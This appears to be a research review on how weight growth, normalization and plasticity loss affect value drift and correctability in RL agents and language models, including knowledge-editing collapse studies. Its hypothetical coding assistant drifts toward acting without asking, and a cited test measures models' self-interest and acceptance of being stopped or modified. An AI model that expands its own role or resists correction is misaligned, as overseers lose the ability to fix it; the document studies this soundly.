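Using some normalization seems to matter more than which type, at least in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). A simulated robot almost completely failed to learn to insert a peg when its critic was unnormalized, but it learned well with layer normalization or with a method that also constrains the weights. Batch normalization, which rescales signals using statistics from a batch of examples, needs more care. In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), using it in the wrong mode made the critic's errors larger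 and more variable.

*Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports much larger weight norms in batch-normalized critics than in ordinary SAC. Palenicek and colleagues found that these norms grew faster with more updates per observation. Projecting the weights to a fixed norm let their agents benefit from five updates per observation without resets, which they attribute to a steadier effective learning rate.

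Newer designs control both signals and weights. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps both at unit length, and *FlashSAC* (2026) does something similar for robot control. *FlashSAC* states that uncontrolled weight growth makes value estimates more variable and amplifies bootstrapping errors. This is the closest this literature comes to linking weight growth to an agent's evaluations. But both designs also rescale rewards, among other changes, so their success doesn't show what weight control contributes alone.

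Better value estimates do not always improve an agent's performance. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025), several ways of constraining the critic, including layer normalization, improved the value estimates of agents with small policy networks but hardly improved their performance. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that even recent critics with normalization still have some overfitting and instability.

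### Is this value drift?

If an agent's value estimates have grown, they may be inflated, the agent may rank its actions differently, or its reward may have changed. Suppose the daily assistant can ask before editing, edit straight away, or rewrite the whole module, which it has never tried.

| What has changed | Ask first | Edit | Rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: estimates are accurate | 10 | 9 | 5 | Ask first |
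| All estimates have risen equally | 110 | 109 | 105 | Ask first |
| The untried action has risen most | 30 | 29 | 60 | Rewrite |
| The developer now rewards rewriting | 10 | 9 | 12 | Rewrite |

The assistant rewrites the module in both of the last two rows, but for different reasons. In the third row, rewriting would earn it 5, and its value estimate would start to fall. In the fourth row, it would earn 12 and keep rewriting. The third row is therefore more like a false belief about what earns reward than a new goal.

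Even slightly uneven inflation can change the ranking of actions, because the differences between their values are often tiny compared with the estimates. In the control tasks studied in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026), the typical difference was between 1/330 and 1/22 of the size of the values. If estimates are around 330 and actions differ by about 1, overestimating one action by 1% is enough to rank it first.

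This happened in Yue and colleagues' agents. Their rewards came from a fixed dataset and never changed, but their preferred actions moved to the extremes. The critic is the part of such an agent that evaluates actions, so this would count as value drift if it lasted. Whether it lasts depends on new data, which an offline agent never gets. Most of the agents in the other experiments recovered once they had seen enough new data. The new preferences also served no recognisable purpose. In one of Yue and colleagues' maze tasks, an agent that had been doing fairly well stopped reaching the goal at all once its values diverged.

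The experiments give less support to the idea that weight growth is the cause. In a diverging critic, weights and estimates grow together because the same loop drives both. Weight decay should have worked well if large weights were the main problem, but it helped only partly in one study and hardly at all in the other. Normalizing the features worked much better, even though it left the final layer's weights free to grow. These critics seem to have diverged for lack of activation normalization rather than lack of weight control.

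The loop also requires bootstrapping. Reward models and GRPO do without it, so neither can inflate its scores in this way.

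## Does long training make agents drift or stop learning?

A diverging critic changes its value estimates far too much. Activation normalization can prevent that, but it also means that if the weights keep growing, each update changes the agent a little less than the one before. Such an agent would tend to keep whatever values it has, including any that its developers want to change.

### How growth slows learning

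The effective learning rate of weights θ that feed a normalized layer is η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient steps and η/‖θ‖ for standardised steps such as Adam's, where η is the nominal learning rate.

If the weight norm grows from 1 to 10, the effective learning rate falls 100-fold for plain steps and tenfold for standardised ones. A step that turns the original weights by 0.57 degrees would turn the larger ones by 0.0057 degrees if it is plain, and by 0.057 degrees if its length is standardised.

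The 100-fold fall takes much longer, though, because plain steps get shorter as the weights grow and so add less to the norm. At the growth rates calculated earlier, the daily assistant's normalized weights would reach a norm of 10 after about 2.7 years of standardised steps, or about 137 years of plain ones. After one year, the effective learning rate would be about a sixth of its original value with standardised steps and about a ninth with plain ones. Both kinds of training therefore slow down at a similar pace, with the effective learning rate falling roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

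### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Psychologists described plasticity loss in artificial networks around 2000. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed how severe it can be in modern ones. They gave an image network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images and then tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks that scored up to 88% on early tasks did little or no better than a simple linear model by the 2,000th.

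In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it did worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

In a third experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated ant-like robot walk forwards. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the agent did worse after each change. When the friction stayed the same, its performance still collapsed after rising for about three million steps, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode.

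The ant's weights grew steadily as it failed. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, helped the ant and kept the image network learning through at least 5,000 tasks. But it made the ant's weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation, which restarts a few little-used units at a time, worked best.

These results fit the idea that growing weights make a network rigid, but they don't isolate weight growth as the cause. Most units in the failing ant's network had also become inactive, and the network that learned 100 kinds of object lost plasticity despite batch normalization and weight decay.

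The tasks also changed more abruptly than an assistant's work probably would. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks on random labels and replaced some of them at intervals. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, while replacing all of them at once did the most. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise reports that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

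Small language models can lose some of their ability to learn even without abrupt changes in their training data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each language before the next. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. The models first got better at learning Vietnamese and later got worse. Three of the smaller models also eventually got worse when the researchers mixed all eight languages together instead of switching between them.

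Larger models held out for longer. The researchers estimated that a model with P parameters starts to lose plasticity after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the loss by about 77%. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often obscured it, so this is a much milder problem than the ant's collapse.

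### Keeping the effective learning rate constant

The clearest evidence that weight growth can cause plasticity loss is the experiment described earlier, in which Lyle and colleagues shuffled the image labels 500 times in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Because the labels were random, nothing a network memorised in one round could help it in the next, so its performance depended only on how well it could still learn.

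As the weights grew, the network without layer normalization became too sensitive to updates, while the network with it became not sensitive enough. Rescaling the normalized network's weights fixed its low sensitivity without changing its outputs, so the benefit must have come from restoring the effective learning rate.

Lyle and colleagues turned this into a training method called Normalize-and-Project:

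1. Put a normalization layer before every nonlinear step in the network, such as a ReLU.
2. Make an ordinary training update.
3. Rescale each layer's weights W to their norm at the start of training, ρ, by replacing W with ρW/‖W‖.

For example, if a layer started with a norm of 5 and its weights have grown to (6, 8), which has a norm of 10, the third step shrinks them to (3, 4). The outputs stay the same, but the next standardised update turns the weights twice as far. The rescaling can be infrequent. In agents that played Atari games, doing it every 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results as doing it after every step.

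The normalization layers have a few adjustable numbers that rescale and shift the signals, and these need separate treatment. Leaving them uncontrolled did no harm on single tasks, but controlling them was critical when an agent learned several games in a row.

In that test, Lyle and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on ten Atari games one after another and then on all ten again. In the second round, the agent with Normalize-and-Project learned each game about as well as a new network would, while an ordinary Rainbow agent did poorly. However, they restarted the learning rate schedule at the start of every game, which requires knowing when the task has changed, and a coding assistant's developer often would not know that.

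The schedule mattered because Rainbow needed the slowdown in learning that weight growth had provided. When Lyle and colleagues held the effective learning rate constant, the agent often did worse than one whose weights could grow, and in some games it hardly improved. Some parts of the value function apparently require very small updates to learn. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule, from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, solved the problem, and across 57 games this version outperformed both ordinary Rainbow and the version with growing weights. In several games, the score rose sharply only near the end of the schedule.

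Weight growth is therefore not always harmful to a critic, because it makes updates smaller, and small updates help refine what the critic has learned. But a continual learner also needs large updates to learn something new, and weight growth never makes updates large again.

An agent that keeps its plasticity through Normalize-and-Project could still undergo value drift, because the method does not rescale the network's final layer. That layer has no normalization after it and produces a critic's estimates or a reward model's scores. Its weights can still grow unevenly and reorder the agent's preferences while the weights in the rest of the network stay at a fixed size.

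The final layer also keeps learning as its weights grow. If its output is w·φ, where φ is the list of features from the layer before, then changing w by Δw changes the output by Δw·φ, however large w is. An agent with normalized hidden layers and no weight control might become rigid in how it represents situations but keep revising how it scores them.

### Is weight growth the cause or a side effect?

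Weight growth can cause plasticity loss in normalized networks, as the rescaling experiment shows. But other things cause it too, and the weight norm is a poor predictor of how well a network can still learn.

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, repeated two of Dohare and colleagues' image experiments with a range of training methods. On the task with 100 kinds of object, the networks with the most inactive units had the smallest weights. The rank correlation between inactivity and weight size was −0.95 across eight methods (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This is probably because an inactive unit receives no gradient, so nothing offsets the shrinkage from weight decay. On the task with pairs of objects, weight size depended mainly on whether the network used batch normalization.

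Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a similar mismatch in language models. Their 53-million-parameter model got better at learning Vietnamese over the first seven cycles while its weights grew. The 106-million-parameter model started to get worse after the eighth cycle, even though its weights shrank from then until the twentieth. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) describes a deep linear network whose weights grew steadily without any loss of plasticity.

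These findings are compatible with weight growth being a cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss* points out that a network whose units have all stopped responding also stops passing on the gradients that would make its weights grow. The most damaged networks can therefore have modest weights. Comparing norms across networks doesn't distinguish this case from one where growth did the damage, which requires an intervention such as rescaling.

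A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input passes on no gradient, so its incoming weights can't learn. A unit that is always on keeps learning but only passes its input straight through, so the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated patterns. Robine and colleagues countered both problems by shifting each unit's threshold slightly after every batch of examples, until the unit was active about half the time. On the task with 100 kinds of object, their networks did better than networks retrained from scratch at each stage, even though they had some of the largest weights in the comparison. This suggests that large weights were not the main obstacle on that task.

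**Curvature.** Inactive units can't be the whole explanation either, because Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that networks often lose plasticity without them. They attribute much of the lost plasticity to curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, an update that would normally help can overshoot. To test whether any movement of the weights would cause this, they compared training with a random walk whose steps had the same length. Training increased curvature more, and made the network more likely to get worse on some examples when it improved on others. Random steps should make the weights grow about as much as training does, so growth alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also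 favours curvature, and reports that no earlier explanation, including weight growth, was sufficient in all the settings it tested.

A layer's weights stretch signals more in some directions than in others, by factors called singular values. A layer with singular values of 10 and 0.1 has almost the same weight norm as one with two singular values of 7.07. But if a new task depends on the weaker direction, the first layer passes back a learning signal about 70 times smaller. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) found that the gap between the largest and smallest singular values grew roughly exponentially in most layers during training on changing labels.

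They then tested the effect of this gap separately from weight size. They created networks with different numbers of normal-sized singular values, made the rest tiny, and rescaled every network to the same norm. The fewer large singular values a network had, the longer it took to memorise a set of images. Their remedy is to clip every singular value to a set range, such as one half to two. Limiting only the largest values or projecting the weights to a fixed norm is not enough, because the smallest values can still shrink.

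Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) try to unify these explanations in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*. A network has dynamical isometry when its layers neither stretch nor shrink small changes to their inputs, so all the relevant singular values are close to 1. They argue that losing this property makes some changes to the network's behaviour much easier to learn than others.

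Suppose a network responds 100 times as strongly to training in one direction as in another. The learning rate has to be small enough for the strong direction, or training becomes unstable. A step that corrects the whole error in the strong direction then corrects only 1% of the error in the weak one. If both responses became ten times weaker, the developer could compensate by making the learning rate ten times larger, but no single learning rate can fix the imbalance between them. On this view, developers can correct for uniform growth, but uneven growth does lasting damage to plasticity. Uneven growth, unlike uniform growth, can also reorder an agent's preferences.

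The way an agent samples its past experience can also make it rigid, whatever the size or shape of its weights. Many reinforcement learning agents store all their experience and learn from random samples of it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, show that after k rounds the newest experience contributes only about 1/k of the learning signal, or about 0.1% after 1,000 rounds. Sampling recent experience more often improved their agents' performance on a range of games and control tasks.

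Learning large values can also make a critic less able to learn new ones. In another experiment in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss*, networks learned random numbers with a constant added to all of them, then learned a new set. Networks did worse on the new set when the constant had been larger, and layer normalization reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. A critic that has learned inflated values might therefore be slow to learn accurate ones later, even if its weights have stopped growing.

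Because plasticity loss has so many causes, remedies seem to work best in combination. In the same study, layer normalization and L2 regularization together prevented most plasticity loss in image classification, though neither did so reliably alone. But L2 regularization interfered with learning in the Atari agents, perhaps because it removed the slowdown that Rainbow turned out to need.

### What rigidity would mean for an agent's values

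These experiments measured accuracy, loss and reward, so any conclusion about values is an inference. Suppose the daily assistant scores asking before a risky edit at 2 and editing straight away at 1, and a flaw in its reward narrows the gap by 0.1 each night. A new assistant would prefer to edit straight away after 11 nights. If weight growth had reduced the effective learning rate of the relevant weights tenfold, the gap would narrow by 0.01 a night and the switch would take 101 nights, giving the developer more than three months to notice and fix the flaw.

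But the lower effective learning rate slows corrections as much as it slows bad lessons. If programmers decided that the assistant should stop asking about a certain kind of edit, it would keep asking for more than three months. Rigidity also only delays bad lessons, so a flaw that nobody fixes will still change the assistant's preferences eventually.

Timing makes this worse, because an assistant learns fastest just after release, when its developer has had the least time to find flaws in the reward. If the assistant picked up a habit in ten nights during its first month, removing it 2.7 years later could take about 100 nights. The assistant's values would then be stable but wrong. The reward would have taught the habit, so this would not be value drift caused by weight growth, but growth would have helped to preserve it.

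Evidence suggests that early learning can persist in this way. Researchers call it primacy bias when early training data make a network worse at later tasks. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, found that temporarily raising the effective learning rate helped networks replace features learned earlier. They fixed the weight norm by projection, so the nominal learning rate controlled the effective one exactly, and raised the learning rate either on a schedule or when the loss suggested that the task had changed. This improved performance on new data in image classification and reinforcement learning. The increase had to be temporary because networks need small updates to make fine adjustments.

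A developer could use the same method to make an old assistant correctable again. While the rate was high, the assistant would also learn more readily from flawed rewards, and it might lose good values along with bad ones. Raising the nominal learning rate without rescaling the weights would add another risk, because the final layer of a reward model or critic has not slowed down as the normalized layers have. A tenfold increase meant to restore learning in the normalized layers would also make the final layer's updates ten times larger, which could cause drift.

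Rigidity may also be partial. Rosseau and colleagues describe a network as "locally rigid" in directions where training barely changes its outputs, though it can be flexible in others. An assistant might keep learning new programming libraries while its preference for asking before it acts hardly changed. Users would see it improving and have no reason to suspect that this preference was stuck.

General measures of a network's health could miss this too. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed a network that scored well on two common measures of how varied its internal features are, yet could make no progress on a particular task. A randomly initialised network could remove nearly all of its error on that task in a single step. The measures failed because they were calculated only from the network and its inputs, not from what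 it had to learn.

To find out whether an assistant's values can still be corrected, a developer would therefore have to try correcting them. The developer could adapt Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' Vietnamese test by copying the assistant every few months, training the copy to reverse some harmless preference, counting how many nights this takes, and then deleting the copy. If the number kept rising while the assistant learned new programming libraries as fast as ever, its preferences, but not its skills, would be becoming rigid.

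## Do language models' weights grow under repeated updates?

Language models' weights usually grow with repeated updates, but how fast depends on the kind of update. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to enlarge all the layers together. Knowledge editing, which writes single facts directly into a few layers, can make those layers' weights more than a hundred times larger. By that point, the model has usually stopped working. Editing is the clearest case because researchers have measured the weights across thousands of separate updates.

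### How an edit changes the weights

Suppose a programming library renames a function, but the daily assistant keeps using the old name. The developer could retrain the assistant on the new documentation or edit that one fact. The most widely studied editing methods, called locate-then-edit, work in two steps:

1. Choose a layer that helps the model recall facts, and search for an output from that layer that would make the model give the new name. No weights change yet.
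2. Change one matrix, or grid of weights, so that the layer produces this output when the function comes up. Disturb its outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of making 10,000 knowledge edits to five of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. With the MEMIT method, the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size. With AlphaEdit, which is designed to better preserve existing knowledge, they roughly doubled. These norms never fell, and the other layers did not change.

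Llama-3-8B normalizes activations throughout, but this cancels growth only when everything feeding a normalized layer grows by the same factor. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the normalization acts on that total. If one layer's output grows tenfold while the others stay the same, the others make up a smaller share of the total.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured how much the edited layers contribute to the combined size of all the layers' outputs. One of the five edited layers accounted for about 1% before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. The researchers argue that edits succeed partly because the edited layers' outputs outweigh those of the rest of the network, and that this eventually ruins abilities that depend on the other layers.

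### The feedback loop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth can speed up. Let W be the matrix being edited and k the input that represents the fact, so that the layer currently produces v_old = Wk. If v_new is the output that the search found, the simplest edit is

W_new = W + (v_new − v_old)kᵀ/‖k‖².

The squared norm of the matrix then changes by an exact amount:

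‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

For example, suppose W has a single row, (3, 4), and k is (1, 0). The layer outputs 3, and the search sets a target of 5. The edit changes W to (5, 4), and the squared norm rises from 25 to 41, an increase of 5² − 3². With a target of 2, the squared norm would have fallen to 20. Weights therefore grow only if the new outputs are, on average, larger than the old ones.

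In practice they are, and the difference gets bigger as the weights grow:

1. Larger weights produce a larger v_old.
2. The search starts from v_old and tends to end at a v_new that is larger still.
3. Writing v_new into the matrix enlarges the weights.
4. The next edit starts from these larger weights.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues established the second step by measurement, not proof. When they plotted the average squared size of v_old and v_new against ‖W‖², both rose roughly in a straight line, but v_new rose more steeply. If the slopes are s_old and s_new, each edit multiplies the squared norm by about

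R = 1 + (s_new − s_old)/‖k‖²,

leaving aside a constant term. Because R is greater than 1, the growth is exponential. If R were 1.001, the norm would double after about 1,400 edits and reach ten times its original size after about 4,600. The researchers tracked the norm during MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B and to GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights. In both cases, its logarithm rose close to a straight line, as exponential growth predicts.

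This is much faster than growth from the perpendicular steps described earlier, which each add a fixed amount to the squared norm. It is more like simple Hebbian learning, where each increase is proportional to the weights' current size.

Several editing methods already limit the size of each change, but this doesn't break the loop, because a change of the same size adds much more to the squared norm when the weights are already large. If ‖k‖ is 1, raising an output from 3 to 4 adds 7 to the squared norm, while raising one from 100 to 101 adds 201.

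### Fixing the size of the target

The remedy proposed by Liu, Zhu and colleagues is Norm-Anchor Scaling. Before writing v_new into the matrix, it rescales the vector to a standard length τ without changing its direction:

v_new ← τ · v_new/‖v_new‖.

They set τ by making trial edits to 1,000 facts in the original model and averaging the squared lengths of the targets. Each later edit enlarges the weights if v_old is shorter than τ and shrinks them if it is longer. The norm therefore settles at a finite value, much as under weight decay. In the example above, if τ were 4, the next edit using the same k would change (5, 4) to (4, 4).

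The researchers added this rescaling step to four editing methods and tested them on CounterFact, a standard collection of 20,877 false facts for a model to learn. They considered a model collapsed when its overall editing score fell to 60 or below. With MEMIT, Llama-3-8B collapsed after about 400 edits without rescaling and 1,500 with it. With AlphaEdit, it collapsed after about 4,000 edits without rescaling, but took all 20,877 edits without collapsing when rescaling was added. On average across the four methods, models with rescaling took at least about four times as many edits before collapsing.

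At the points where the original methods collapsed, average editing success was 51.9% without rescaling and 89.3% with it. This average covers the edited facts, rephrased questions about them, and related facts that should have stayed the same. Each test compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, so 51.9% is barely better than guessing. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rescaling, because it was made exactly where the methods without it had failed. On GPT-J, rescaling allowed only 1.2 to 2 times as many edits, though AlphaEdit already managed 17,000 there without it.

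Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits, each to a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B, and found that rescaled edits worked about as well as ordinary ones. This suggests that rescaling does not work by making every edit weaker. The exact value of τ mattered little, but results were more sensitive to the order of the edits. When the hardest edits came first, MEMIT with rescaling scored 69 after 1,000 edits, compared with 80 in the usual order.

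### Is the growth really exponential?

Other measurements suggest that exponential growth doesn't last. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the norm of one edited matrix in GPT-J, with and without the paper's remedy, REVIVE.

| Edits | Norm with MEMIT | Norm with MEMIT and REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
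| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 156.5 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 161.4 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

With MEMIT alone, the norm grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold over the next 8,000. The later growth is uneven and looks closer to linear than exponential. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,600 MEMIT edits, so growth may be exponential only until a model collapses.

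A theoretical analysis gives different growth rates for different methods. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, prove upper limits on how large the weights can get:

- **Methods that ignore earlier edits**, such as ordinary MEMIT, can add up to a fixed amount each time, so growth is at most linear.
- **Methods that protect earlier edits**, such as AlphaEdit, become more cautious as edits accumulate. The limit on the change from the nth edit is proportional to 1/n, and these limits add up to logarithmic growth.
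- **The researchers' own method** gives the result of making all the edits at once to the original model, and the total change stays below a constant.

These limits rule out exponential growth only if the inputs and the required corrections never exceed a fixed size, as the proof assumes. The researchers note that both can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse, and the weights can then explode. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe essentially the same loop. In one test, a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits worked for about 6,000 edits before the model's weights grew dramatically and its performance dropped sharply.

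Their own method avoids the loop because it calculates every target from the original weights, so later growth cannot inflate the targets. They used it to make 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, another open-weight model. Between the 1,000th edit and the last, the norms of the five edited layers rose by only 4% to 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%.

### Size or direction?

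In these studies, edited models generally failed as their weights grew, and remedies that slowed the growth kept them working for longer. It is less clear that the growth itself caused the failures. For example, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the edited matrix and the original, which raised MEMIT's overall score on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits from 50 to 72. But the penalty discourages any change to the weights, including rotation, so this result can't separate the effect of size from the effect of direction.

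Zhang and colleagues tested whether the direction of a weight change matters when its size is fixed. They divided the directions in which Llama-3-8B's matrices act on signals into ten groups, ranked by how much they stretch signals, and added random changes of the same size to one group at a time. Changes to the strongest directions badly damaged the model's general abilities, while equally large changes to the weakest did little harm.

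REVIVE uses this finding by removing any part of an edit that affects the dominant directions. It places no limit on the norm, yet the norm rose by only 55% over 10,000 edits. This suggests that the explosive growth may partly result from edits that disrupt the dominant directions. Norm-Anchor Scaling is better evidence that size matters, because it changes only the length of each target and keeps its direction. But it also changes the mixture of facts stored in the matrix, whereas the rescaling in Lyle and colleagues' image experiment left the network's outputs unchanged.

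### What the editing studies measured

The editing studies tested whether a model gave the new answer, whether it could answer rephrased questions, and whether it still got related facts right. Some also checked for repetitive text or used standard tests of language understanding. None measured values or asked models to choose between outcomes, so the results support the claim that repeated updates make weights grow, but they don't directly test whether that growth changes how a model evaluates outcomes.

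Language models' weights do grow unevenly, in a way that could reorder preferences. Suppose the daily assistant's habit of asking before a risky edit depends mainly on layers its developer never edits. If the edited layers came to supply 85% of the signal, that habit would lose influence, just as a frozen caution weight does when the speed weight keeps growing.

But the assistant would probably have stopped writing usable code by then. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B's general abilities fell to almost nothing after 3,000 MEMIT edits. A developer would notice that long before thinking to check the assistant's values. Moderate growth, as with AlphaEdit, seems a better place to look for changed preferences, because the model can keep working for thousands of edits while the balance between its layers shifts.

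Edited models are also overconfident, which looks like sharpening but seems to have a different cause. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that the original Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 49% to facts it knew, while models edited with AlphaEdit and MEMIT assigned 75% and 77% to newly written facts. The search for the target output had gone on too long. Stopping the search as soon as the new answer became the most likely one lowered these figures to 33% and 41%.

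### Fine-tuning

Developers who want to change a model's behaviour, as opposed to a single fact, normally fine-tune it. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, compared the weights of Llama-2-7B before and after three kinds of further training:

- **Continued pretraining** on 20 billion tokens of Python code, which adjusted all the weights.
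- **Full fine-tuning** on 110,000 programming questions and answers, which also adjusted all the weights.
- **Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA)** on the same questions. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each matrix, which developers can later merge into it.

The norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the model's weights, rose in all three cases. Some growth is expected with any training data, since even random changes tend to lengthen the weight vector.

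Gupta, Fang and colleagues think this growth did no harm because all the matrices grew together. They contrast it with editing, where a few matrices grow while the rest stay frozen. Every editing method they tried on two older models enlarged the weights. In one of the models, signals in the later layers shrank to about half their normal size after 2,000 edits. A developer who retrains only a few of the daily assistant's layers each night to save money might therefore run a greater risk than one who retrains them all.

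These measurements cover one model and a single round of each kind of training, so they are weak evidence about hundreds of rounds in a row. Growth isn't inevitable either, since the weights of one of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' language models shrank for many cycles of training. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is how the daily assistant learns. If its developer uses Adam, the argument about perpendicular steps still applies and implies slow growth, but the rate would depend on the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps.

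### More weight decay before release

Stronger weight decay during pretraining seems to make a language model easier to change later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters using different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned each model on 12 tasks. Six tasks involved step-by-step reasoning, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one trained the model to give safer answers, which a separate reward model scored for harmfulness.

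Models pretrained with weight decay above the usual 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, including on the safety task. On the reasoning tasks, the best value tested was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. Too much decay was harmful, and a value of 10 badly damaged pretraining.

For the model that trained longest, raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased loss on unseen text, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have picked the one that was harder to adapt. Han and colleagues caution that for very large models with very long training, the lower loss might still be worth more than the extra plasticity.

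Smaller weights are only one possible explanation. By the equilibrium formula given earlier, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 should reduce the norm to about a third, which would raise the effective learning rate in normalized layers. But Han and colleagues also found that, with stronger decay, models overfitted the training data less, had simpler attention matrices, and held information in a form that a basic classifier could read more easily. The last effect could give a model a head start on new tasks without making it learn any faster.

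The safety task comes closest to measuring whether developers can still change a model's values. Its results suggest that weight decay could make a model less rigid, at least during one round of fine-tuning. But a model that learns safer answers more easily might also unlearn them more easily if later training rewarded something else.

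## Do language models' values change with further training, and is weight growth the cause?

Language models' values change with further training, sometimes unintentionally. Most of the known changes seem to come from what the models learned, and there is little evidence that larger weights caused any of them. This is partly because researchers who edit facts into models have measured weights but not values, and those who study values have mostly not measured weights.

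### How to measure a change in values

One way to measure a model's values is to ask it contentious questions and record which side it takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They collected five answers to each question at intervals during training. GPT-4o then estimated how likely it was that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates over a topic's 50 questions gives the model's probability of taking each stance on that topic.

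Drift magnitude is the change in one of these probabilities over a phase of training. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means nearly all the change happened in the first tenth of training.

A large drift magnitude could come from sharpening alone, where a model gives its most common answer more often but its preferences stay in the same order. Suppose a model supports a policy in 55% of its answers, is neutral in 30% and opposes it in 15%. If the scores behind these choices all doubled, the percentages would become 73%, 22% and 5%. The drift magnitude for support would be 0.18, although the order of the three stances would not change.

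Small changes are also hard to tell from noise, because a model's answers to the same question vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure that noise. His test has 30 questions about self-interest (whether a model declines options that would expand its own resources or role) and 30 about oversight (whether it accepts being stopped or modified), each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests. He measures drift as the change in the percentage of answers that a separate model classifies as aligned.

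Each version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, 2 of 40 such comparisons looked statistically significant, which is what chance would produce. Most of the noise came from the models being tested, so asking more questions would reduce it more than using a better classifier would.

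Kaplan could then work out the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

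To create drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's aligned answers on self-interest fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little to detect. With the same weights and reasoning off, they fell by 30.4 points.

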